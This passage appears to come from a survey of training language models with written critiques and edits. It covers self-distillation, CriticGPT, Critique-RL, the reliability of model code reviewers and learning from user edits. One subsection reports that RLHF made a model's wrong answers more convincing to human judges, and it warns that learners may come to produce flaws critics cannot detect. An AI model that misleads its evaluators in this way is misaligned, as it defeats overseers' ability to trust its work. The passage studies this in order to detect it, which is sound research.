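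Song and colleagues saw this in Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie. After multi-turn training, the learner's second answers were right 64% of the time but its first answers only 35%, compared with 37% after training without critiques. In a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a grid, second answers were right 84% of the time, while first answers stayed at 38% with or without critiques. The one exception was Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. Multi-turn training raised the accuracy of first answers there to 95%, compared with 13% without critiques.

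Their solution, *self-distillation*, generates the second answer with the critique in view but trains the learner to give it as a first answer. Each second answer changes the learner in the direction

( R(y₁) − b ) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

Here R(y₁) is the second answer's reward and b is a *baseline*, the reward it is compared with. The last term is the change to the learner that most increases its probability of writing y₁ when it sees only the question. The difference R(y₁) − b is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

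The baseline is often the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Suppose the learner answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, so its average first-turn reward is 0.25. It then revises all eight answers. The table shows the advantages if every revision is right and if one is wrong.

| Outcome of the eight revisions | Baseline: average second-turn reward | Baseline: average first-turn reward |
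|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 − 1 = 0 for each | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for each |
| Seven right, one wrong: each right answer | 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Seven right, one wrong: the wrong answer | 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

With the second-turn baseline, the learner learns nothing from eight correct revisions, even though it still gets most of its first answers wrong. This would happen 66% of the time if each revision had an independent 95% chance of being correct. So the more helpful the critiques are, the less the learner gains from them. With the first-turn baseline, however, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks to zero only when the learner's first answers are all correct too.

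In theory, each update should also include a correction, because the learner wrote y₁ in response to x₁ and not x₀. The correction is the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two prompts. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of around e¹⁴². Song and colleagues therefore leave the correction out. This biases the updates, but training was more stable and gave better results than when they kept a limited form of the correction.

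### Learning to predict the critique

Training on the text of the critique also helps. A second method by Song and colleagues trains the learner to predict the critique from the question and its own answer, alongside multi-turn reinforcement learning.

The benefit is easiest to see when the learner almost always fails. Before training, it solved Binary Matrix about once in 1,000 attempts, and failed attempts earned no reward. At that rate, estimating even one component of the update from rewards can take on the order of 1,000 attempts, but every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict. In a simplified model of early training, Song and colleagues prove that predicting critiques can change parts of the learner's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

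The experiments for both methods used an 8-billion-parameter learner and a 235-billion-parameter critic. The table shows the quality of the learner's first answers, without any critique. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems, and the results on it are from after training on a collection called DAPO. LitBench is a story-writing test in which a model rates the stories from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Rewards, no critiques | Multi-turn training | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
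|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on the puzzles, where the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, but only 2 to 4 points on MATH500. Self-distillation was much less effective on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when the critiques indicated only whether the previous answer was correct. Training only on the correct revisions, which is close to the 2023 method, also did worse than self-distillation.

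However, some of these critiques gave away the solution. In a published example from Shortest Path, the learner wrongly says that no route exists. The critique lists every square on a valid route, and the learner's second answer turns the list into moves. In a mathematics example, the critique points out an addition error and gives the correct total. Critiques like these are almost demonstrations, and they came from a much larger model. The results are good evidence for the training methods, but they don't show that a person's vaguer comments would help as much.

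Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested training on explanations alone, without an outside critic. A coding agent with 4 billion parameters tried to fix a bug, saw the test results, and explained which decision had mattered and when the lesson would apply. The researchers then trained it only on the explanation's text, not on its actions, and didn't show it its old explanations in later attempts.

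After 20 updates, the agent solved 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. Reinforcement learning on test results reached 48.0% after 40 updates, only six fewer bugs. Still, the explanations seem to have taught the agent something about individual steps. Training on them made 32% of its correct steps and 21% of its incorrect steps more likely, while reinforcement learning made about 45% of both more likely. The agent wrote its own explanations, so we don't know whether people's explanations would work as well. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also recommends that agents learn to predict the feedback they receive, because using it only as a hint brought modest gains.

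### Mixing critiques with scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* with questions that a model fails to learn to answer from scores alone. After reinforcement learning, their 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the group's average, so the update is zero.

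The learner retried these failed questions after receiving one of three kinds of critique. It solved 7.1% of them when told only that its solution was incorrect, and 6.9% when also given the correct final answer. A step-by-step assessment by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, raised the figure to 55.4%. The 6.9% result is surprising because the learner could have copied the answer from the critique. It seems to have needed an explanation of where its reasoning failed.

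The training method, Critique-GRPO, extends *GRPO*, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. If all the first answers to a question are wrong, the learner revises them using critiques, and some of the revisions are added to the group, correct ones first. If one correct revision joins seven wrong answers, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. The learner trains to give the revision without seeing the critique, with extra weight on words it would have been unlikely to write.

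The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Scores only (the better of two versions) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Scores and a verdict of right or wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Scores, a verdict and the true answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Scores and step-by-step reasons | 47.1% | 68.3% |

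Both learners did better with more informative critiques. Step-by-step reasons raised their scores by 2.5 and 2.2 points over a bare verdict. But over 70% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from two small tests, where the difference was about five questions.

It is also unclear how much of the total improvement comes from the critiques. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training on a random critique-guided revision raised the average by only 0.6 points. Preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. Those last two parts depend on having revisions, but simply adding critiques to an existing training process is unlikely to produce a gain of four or five points.

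The critic also didn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% with critiques it wrote itself, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the learner go back over its mistakes, and less from knowledge that only the critic has.

### Critiques from people who use the result

After the 2023 study, no experiment trained a learner on critiques from people until *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which also compared them with critiques from models. The models Inkling-Small and Qwen3.8-27B each generated 100 websites. Twenty-four people then carried out tasks on the sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, and afterwards wrote comments on what was hard to use. For the model critiques, one model watched the recordings and inferred where people had run into trouble,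 another tried to use the sites, and a third only read the code.

A coding agent revised each website in response to each set of critiques. The learner writes a site over many steps, so to turn a revision into a training example, the researchers traced each changed line back to the step that wrote it and edited that step, as though the learner had written the new code the first time. They left the learner's original reasoning in place, so it may sometimes contradict the new code.

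They tested the critiques twice. First, an agent attempted 100 tasks on a sample of the revised sites. Then the trained learners generated 14 new sites, and the agent attempted 184 tasks on those.

| Source of critiques | Number | Tasks completed on revised sites (Inkling, Qwen) | Tasks completed on new sites after training (Inkling, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81%, 94% | 78.8%, 83.7% |
| People's written comments | 341 | 83%, 93% | 75.5%, 86.4% |
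| Model that watched recordings of people | 585 | 85%, 94% | 84.8%, 90.8% |
| Model that used the sites | 544 | 86%, 95% | 82.6%, 89.7% |
| Model that read the code | 2,979 | 86%, 97% | 71.7%, 83.2% |

The model that read the code produced by far the most critiques, about 15 per site, and they led to the largest revisions. These critiques were the best or joint best for repairing sites but the worst for training. The revisions may have been so extensive that the results no longer resembled anything the learner would have written, or many of the problems may have been ones that would never have bothered a user. The study can't separate these explanations because the number of critiques varied along with their source.

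Critiques inferred from the recordings gave the best results after training. They also led to larger revisions than people's own comments did. For Qwen's sites, the revisions added an average of 365 lines per site, compared with 188 from comments. For Inkling's, they added 589, compared with 379. People may not mention everything that slows them down, or may not notice it. All 355 recordings took about seven and a half hours to make, or 76 seconds each, and the participants only had to use the sites.

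These differences are less certain than they might seem from the number of tasks. The tasks come from only 14 sites, with about 13 on each, so a single broken site can move a score by seven points. In 400 side-by-side comparisons, human evaluators also rated the learners trained on the recordings highest, but the margins of error overlapped.

People's written comments improved one learner by 2.7 points and made the other 3.3 points worse. Given these mixed results and the small gains in the summary experiment, the evidence for training on human-written critiques is still weak. The large gains on puzzles and mathematics all came from model-written critiques.

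### What makes a critique usable

A useful critique identifies where the answer went wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, show why this matters with a method that needs no revised answer. A teacher scores each word of the learner's own answer, as in on-policy distillation, but here the teacher is a copy of the learner that is given the critique. Words that the critique makes less likely get negative scores. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this method has an advantage over rewriting because the learner trains on the same answer that the critique describes.

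In Kara and Ersoy's study, a larger model that could see a reference solution wrote critiques that repeated the learner's correct steps word for word and replaced the wrong ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner trained on these critiques averaged 35.8% on 30 difficult mathematics problems. It averaged 30.6% when the copy saw only the reference solution, and 19.7% with rewards alone. The reference solution lowered the scores of words throughout the answer, even when the answer was right, because it phrased the same steps differently. A critique that called a step correct without repeating it also lowered the scores throughout. The test was small, and the researchers picked each method's best result from several points in training. Critiques of this kind are also close to edits. Even so, the word-by-word scores support quoting the passage that a comment is about.

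Including a reason or a proposed change in a comment also helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much information a comment contained about a planted error and measured how often a model's revision fixed it. A model wrote the comments, and the experiment involved no training.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
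| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained far more, and the proposed fix alone raised its score by 15 points. Critics should therefore include the fix if they know it, especially for a weak learner, but they can still help by saying only what is wrong. For the online shop's agent, a good critique might be: "At step 6 you opened the file that prints the dates. The dates are already wrong when the shop saves an order, so correct the storage file."

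The learner must also be able to carry out the advice. In the 2023 study, models had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got this exactly right 38.5% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since, but *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that they still did not fully apply good feedback, and that neither their confidence nor the complexity of the problem explained why.

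Robots can have the same difficulty. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model commented on a robot's movements. Adding the comments to the robot's instructions made an untrained policy worse, because it reacted to the presence of the text rather than its meaning. After the policy learned to use the comments on 36 tasks, its success rate on 11 other tasks rose from 7% to 73% in one condition and from 30% to 48% in another. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to use feedback by rewarding its revisions as well as its first drafts.

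A developer can test for this ability before paying for thousands of critiques. The learner revises perhaps 50 answers twice, once with the critique and once without, and someone who can see the critiques counts how many of the faults each set of revisions fixes. If the counts are about the same, the learner isn't using the critiques, and training on its revisions will teach it little of what the critics meant. A learner that passes this test may still follow mistaken critiques as readily as correct ones, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

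## Checking whether critiques are right

A learner that acts on every critique will also act on the wrong ones, so anyone who trains on critiques needs to know how often the critic is right. The main attraction of critiques is that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced, but a critique helps only if the critic can spot the flaw. For example, if the online shop's agent corrects the report but corrupts the dates of future refunds, an assistant who sees only the report will approve the patch.

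### Missed flaws, false alarms and trivial complaints

A critic can overlook a real flaw (a *missed flaw*), report one that doesn't exist (a *false alarm*), or make a point that is true but unimportant (a *trivial complaint*). *Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. *Precision* is the share of the critic's comments that identify a real flaw.

Suppose a patch has five flaws that matter and a reviewer makes eight comments. Four comments each identify a different one of these flaws, two complain about variable names, and two describe bugs that don't exist. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/8, or 50%. Counting the complaints about names as correct would raise precision to 75%, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how trivial complaints were counted. If the reviewer had made only the three comments they were surest of, and each had identified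 a different flaw that matters, precision would have been 100% but recall only 60%.

### Helping people find flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find more flaws. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, change or ignore.

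Some summaries came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. People working alone found 27% of these flaws, and people with the model's critiques found 45%. Precision hardly changed, as the writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided comments valid and 71% of the assisted ones. With critiques, people made 0.96 valid comments per summary, up from 0.62, and spent little extra time.

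The model would have been a poor replacement for people, who rated its critiques helpful much less often than critiques written by other people. The combination probably worked because people could discard the model's bad suggestions. Even so, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, although they had no time limit and Saunders and colleagues considered the task fairly easy to evaluate.

The researchers also tested whether a model's critiques mention all the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and they compared two ways of choosing the better one:

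- The model estimates the probability that each answer has a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
- The model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each valid critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

If the probabilities pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. This was the case for summaries, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. For adding numbers and answering reading questions, the critiques did better. Some of the information missing from critiques of summaries may be impossible to state as a flaw, since a model might recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any particular mistake. Still, it seems sensible to ask a model critic for both a critique and the probability that the answer is flawed. If it finds no flaw but gives a high probability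 of one, a person should check the answer again.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code, called CriticGPT, in four steps:

1. A programmer inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as though they had found it in a review.
2. They check that an existing model critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They rate several critiques of the code, noting whether each one mentions the planted bug and whether it invents others.
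4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic trains by reinforcement learning to earn high predicted ratings.

The planted bug gives the raters something definite to look for. They agreed with one another less often when the code had no known bug, and critics trained only on code like that did much worse.

Programmers hired to review the same code caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, partly because they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On other code, where ChatGPT had made the mistake itself and a person had already noticed it, the researchers compared critiques by programmers, by CriticGPT, and by programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments.

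| Source of the critique | How often raters preferred it to a programmer's unaided critique | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Most |
| Programmer with CriticGPT | 60.4% | In between |

The difference between the two percentages could be due to chance. The case for keeping a person involved is that the teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while reporting fewer bugs that didn't exist.

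Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. To control this trade-off, the system considers 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique of two passages has a predicted rating of 1.0 and a critique of five has 0.7. If each passage adds a bonus of 0.05, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. If the bonus is 0.2, the longer one scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which bonus would produce the best learner, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

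They also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the work again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" work without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The 24% applies only to work that the critic singled out, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers. Still, the result suggests that a single approval is weak evidence that work has no flaws.

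### Rewarding critics for results

High ratings from people don't guarantee that a critique will help the learner. An alternative is to reward the critic when the learner's revised answer is correct, but Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this makes critics too cautious. On a set of school mathematics problems, their smaller learner got 66% of answers right on the first attempt. A critic that approves every answer would therefore earn an average reward of 0.66 without finding any errors.

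They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. A critic that approved everything would then earn just 0.13. Critics trained this way corrected more wrong answers but also led the learner to abandon more right ones.

The solution has two stages. The first trains the critic only to judge whether answers are right. The second rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct, gives a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalizes drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on competition mathematics for a learner and a critic with 7 billion parameters each.

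| Critic | Correct verdicts | Learner's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.7% |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| Rewarded through revised answers (the better of two earlier methods) | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% |

A weak critic can be worse than none. On another set of mathematics questions, the learner scored 63.4% alone, 59.4% with the imitation-trained critic and 65.7% with Critique-RL. But Critique-RL needs training problems with known answers, which many tasks don't have.

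*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known answer with a judge model. The learner makes five revisions based on each critique, and the judge compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order. If the revisions win eight of the ten comparisons and lose two, the critique scores 0.8.

They compared this critic with one trained on a model's preferences between critiques and with a much larger critic that had no such training. People evaluated both the critiques and the revised answers. Each margin in the table is the win percentage of the critic trained on revisions minus its loss percentage.

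| Compared with | Margin for critiques | Margin for revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Larger critic | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques far more than the larger critic's, but both led to about equally good answers. The preference-trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague advice. Someone choosing between critics should therefore compare the revisions they lead to, not just how convincing the critiques sound.

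A judge model can pass its blind spots on to the critic, but the method also improved results on tasks with checkable answers. On the school mathematics problems, training the critic on revisions raised learners' accuracy after revision from 58.1% to 71.0%.

### Model reviewers of code in 2026

Recent models catch nearly all the bugs in short programs, but estimates of their false alarms vary widely. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models rejected an average of 41.9% of correct code when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

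Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and better tests. The models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. They rejected 10.6% of programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also explained and fixed. But of the 135 "correct" programs that at least one model rejected when explaining and fixing, 77 turned out to be defective. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The search for defects concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so the correction may make the models look somewhat better than they are.

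The original benchmark contributed to the confusion because the test code in one of its three collections defined checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. When a critic disagrees with an answer key, the answer key may be wrong.

When most of the work is good, precision can be low even if the false-alarm rate is low. The table takes 100 programs and applies Farrag's corrected rates for reviews with explanations and fixes.

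| Programs with a bug | Bugs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.6 | 3.0 | 94% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

As the learner improves, a larger share of the critic's objections will be wrong, even if the critic is as good as before. Acting on these wrong objections can do damage. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. When they rejected a program with no known defect, 28.9% of their edits failed the tests or didn't run.

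These programs were short and came with written requirements. In real projects, much of what a reviewer needs to know, including what the developer wants, isn't written down. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Two AI reviewers, OpenCode and Claude, raised only 3.9% and 3.2% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. In one case, OpenCode praised a file for its folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist. In another, the AI reviewer recommended also supporting an older version of Python, although the developer had decided to support only a recent one.

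Developers' responses to AI comments depend heavily on what researchers count:

- In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions by AI agents and 56.5% of those by people.
- Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how often developers marked an AI comment as resolved. The figures were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

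Much of the gap probably exists because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Neither figure measures accuracy, since developers can ignore a correct comment or accept a wrong one. Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112 of them the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. In another 114 the developer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion. But only about 7% of unresolved comments got any reply, so the reasons for the rest are unknown.

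Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared proposed code changes reviewed only by AI with changes reviewed only by humans. Developers merged 45.2% of the AI-reviewed changes and 68.4% of the human-reviewed ones. Of 98 abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, 60.2% had mostly unhelpful comments, as measured by keywords such as those for crashes and security problems. These figures don't show that the comments caused developers to give up, because people may choose to review the more promising changes, and the researchers didn't measure the comments on merged changes.

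### When judging is easier than doing

Judging work is much easier than doing it when a single piece of evidence can settle the matter. One of Saunders and colleagues' tasks is a logic puzzle in which the solver sets several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution may take a long search, but one broken condition proves an attempt wrong. Similarly, one order with the wrong date proves the shop's report wrong.

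Approving work is harder, because the critic has to rule out every flaw. In the puzzle, the critic can do this by checking each condition. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a patch could damage the shop's software, so approving a patch usually means only that the critic looked and found no flaws.

Judging a solution can also take much the same knowledge as producing one. McAleese and colleagues gave programmers pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one right and one wrong, and 20 minutes to tell which was which without running the code. Critiques from an early version of their critic model didn't significantly help. They suspect the critic had too little computation, since it wrote only one critique of each solution, while the model that wrote the solutions had made many attempts at each problem. Newer critics may well do better. On other questions, even the critique can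 be hard to judge. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which people may be unable to judge without answers to complex economic questions that may depend on predictions about the climate.

### How training can favour hidden flaws

Critics who miss some kinds of flaw more often than others will also change which flaws the learner produces. Suppose a learner's work has 50 obvious flaws, of which critics catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The critics approve 5 obvious flaws and 45 subtle ones. If training rewards approved work, it will discourage obvious flaws far more than subtle ones. The critics will then find fewer flaws, even if the work is no better.

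*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that this happens. People judged a model's answers, typically in three to ten minutes, before and after it was trained on a reward based on human preferences. The training was not meant to make the model misleading, but it made the answers more convincing without making them correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

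The reward in that experiment didn't come from written critiques, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But a critique can discourage only what the critic notices, so the same problem seems likely. A model critic may help by pointing out flaws that people miss. McAleese and colleagues warn, however, that it could also introduce consistent biases, and the learner would then train against a critic that misses the same flaws every time.

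### Three checks on a critic

One way to test a critic is to plant known flaws in real work, mix it with work that has passed careful checks, and count what the critic flags in each. The flawed work gives the critic's recall, and the checked work gives its rate of false alarms. If the critic finds 24 of 30 planted flaws, its true recall for such flaws is probably between 63% and 90%. The flaws should resemble the learner's own past mistakes, because results on one kind of flaw may not apply to another. CriticGPT, for example, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among its planted bugs. Planted errors must also stay out of the learner's training data unless they are correctly labeled.

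If two critics work separately, comparing their lists can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 real flaws, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second critic found 8 of the first critic's 12, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all the flaws. Its 10 flaws would then be two-thirds of a total of 15. Together the critics found 14 different flaws, so about one is still missing.

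This calculation assumes that a flaw one critic misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If both tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher. Pairing critics with different strengths, such as a model and a person who knows the project, therefore helps. Teams don't always do this. In the data collected by Zhong and colleagues, when an AI agent reviewed code written by an AI agent, the code was its own 94% of the time.

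Planted errors can't reveal a type of flaw that nobody thought to plant. Such flaws can be found by inspecting a random sample of approved work more thoroughly than the critic did, with more time, extra tests or evidence of how the work performed in use. Suppose a critic reviews 200 patches, approves 160 and rejects 40, of which 30 are actually flawed. If a close inspection of 40 approved patches finds 2 flawed ones, the critic has probably missed about 8 in all, so its recall is about 30/38, or 79%. But because the sample is so small, the number missed could plausibly be as low as 2 or as high as 26.

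The follow-up is worth repeating after each round of training. If the critic rejects less and less work while the share of flawed patches in the approved sample stays the same or rises, the learner may be getting better at producing flaws the critic can't detect.

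## Editing a finished answer

People can often fix a small fault in an answer faster than they can describe it. If the online shop's agent drafts an email to a customer, a member of staff will probably change the words they dislike and send it.

An edit to a finished answer lies between a per-step correction and a critique. Like a correction, it gives the learner something to imitate, but like a critique, it starts from finished work. It doesn't include the reason for the change. A great advantage is that people already make edits for their own purposes, such as fixing a drafted email they need to send.

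### Three signals from one email

Suppose the agent writes this draft of 40 words:

> Dear Sam, We recorded your order of 3 May under the wrong date. We have corrected our records, and your refund period will run from the right day. We apologize for the mistake.

The member of staff changes "Dear" to "Hi" and the last sentence to "Sorry for all the trouble", which alters 6 of the 40 words. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can train on this edit in three ways:

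- As a demonstration, the learner trains to write the edited email when it sees the original request.
- As a preference, the learner trains to make the edited email more likely relative to the draft. The loss has the same form as the one in Agentic-DPO, with the edited email in place of the teacher's action.
- As a cost, the draft gets a score of 6/40, or 0.15. A second model learns to predict such scores, and the learner trains by reinforcement learning to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

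The edited email still contains the stiff phrase "We regret to inform you that", perhaps because the person was in a hurry. A learner that treats the email as a demonstration will copy this phrase along with the friendlier greeting. Treating the edit as a preference for the edited version is safer, because a half-finished edit is still better than the draft. But a preference gives no information when the person changes nothing, because there is only one version.

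The cost measures only how much the person changed, so an important correction can have a low cost. If the draft had given the wrong date for the order, the cost of correcting "3" to "5" would have been only 1/40, or 0.025, although Sam would care far more about the date than the greeting.

### What the theory assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues compare the three signals mathematically. Their *ideal policy* writes text that people seldom need to edit, while staying fairly close to the model that wrote the drafts. They assume that users tend to move towards what this policy would write. For any two texts A and B,

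(chance of changing A into B) / (chance of changing B into A) = (ideal probability of B) / (ideal probability of A)

The first assumption is that if the ideal policy is four times as likely to write a friendly email as a stiff one, a user is four times as likely to turn the stiff draft into the friendly one as to do the reverse. The second is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of writing the best possible text straight away.

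Under these assumptions, edited texts are closer to the ideal than the drafts. Suppose the gap between the learner's drafts and the ideal is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap. If γ is 0.3, one round of editing reduces the gap to at most 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The assumptions are optimistic about users. As an example of someone who satisfies them, Misra and colleagues describe a person who writes the best text with probability γ and otherwise picks a text at random. The definition of the ideal also depends on how much people edit, so a draft they leave alone counts as good even if they never read it.

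Their guarantees depend on different conditions for each signal:

- With demonstrations, the learner comes to match the edited texts, so a gap of up to about 0.35 can remain however many edits it sees. Collecting new edits on the retrained learner's drafts shrinks the gap again. After five rounds it would be at most 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or 0.08, if each round had enough data.
- With preferences, no such gap remains, and γ doesn't matter. But the pairs have to cover the differences that matter. If every draft is formal and every edit is small, they reveal little about a completely different style of email.
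- With costs, the first assumption about users isn't needed at all. The learner's starting model must sometimes write what the ideal policy would, and the cost must follow a fairly simple rule that a model can learn.

### Letting editing costs choose between policies

No signal is best under all these conditions, and a developer can't easily tell beforehand which ones hold. Misra and colleagues therefore train several policies on the same edits and choose between them in use. Each new request goes to the policy with the lowest value of

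average editing cost so far − α × √( log t / N )

where t is the number of the current request, N is how many requests that policy has handled, and α controls how much the system experiments. Suppose that at request 51 one policy has averaged a cost of 0.30 over 40 emails and another has averaged 0.35 over 10. With α = 0.2, their values are 0.237 and 0.225, so the second policy gets the next email. It has done worse so far, but the system has tried it less.

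Misra and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter learner on summaries and emails. A 32-billion-parameter model simulated the users, editing each draft to suit a written list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief", which the learner never saw. Some training edits applied the whole list (full edits) and others only a random part of it (partial edits). The test user always applied the whole list. The table shows the average editing cost over 200 test requests; lower is better.

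| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice between the three policies above | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, partial edits hurt training on demonstrations, severely for summaries and slightly for emails, but didn't hurt training on preferences. However, the learner trained on preferences often repeated itself until it reached its length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions from its answers.

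Choosing between policies never gave the best result, but it was always within 0.09 of the best. Adding the two losses did better on summaries but fell 0.15 behind on emails with partial edits. The two approaches scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of the worst shortfall, at 0.159 and 0.161. The pattern was similar when a different model simulated the test user. The researchers didn't train a policy on costs, because the version they analysed is too hard to compute.

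A simulated user will edit a draft even if that means changing 95 words in every 100. A person given such a draft would probably start again or settle for something worse. The method assumes that the amount of editing reflects the draft's quality, and either response would make that assumption false.

### Editing to follow someone else's feedback

HelpSteer3, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, does contain edits by people. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part. The collection worked as follows:

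1. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful a model's answer was.
2. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most. They set aside answers that most people found perfect, which needed no editing, and answers that most found useless, which needed a complete rewrite.
3. An editor from a separate group changed the answer to follow the comments and wrote a summary of the changes.
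4. A language model compared the summary with each comment, and the researchers dropped comments that the editor seemed to have ignored.

The researchers collected comments on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461. They trained one model to write comments and another to edit an answer in response to them.

The researchers identified two kinds of bad edit. The first was the early edits, mentioned in the section on human effort, that ignored the comments. The editors had disagreed with the comments, but in a sample of these cases that the researchers inspected, the commenters were right much more often.

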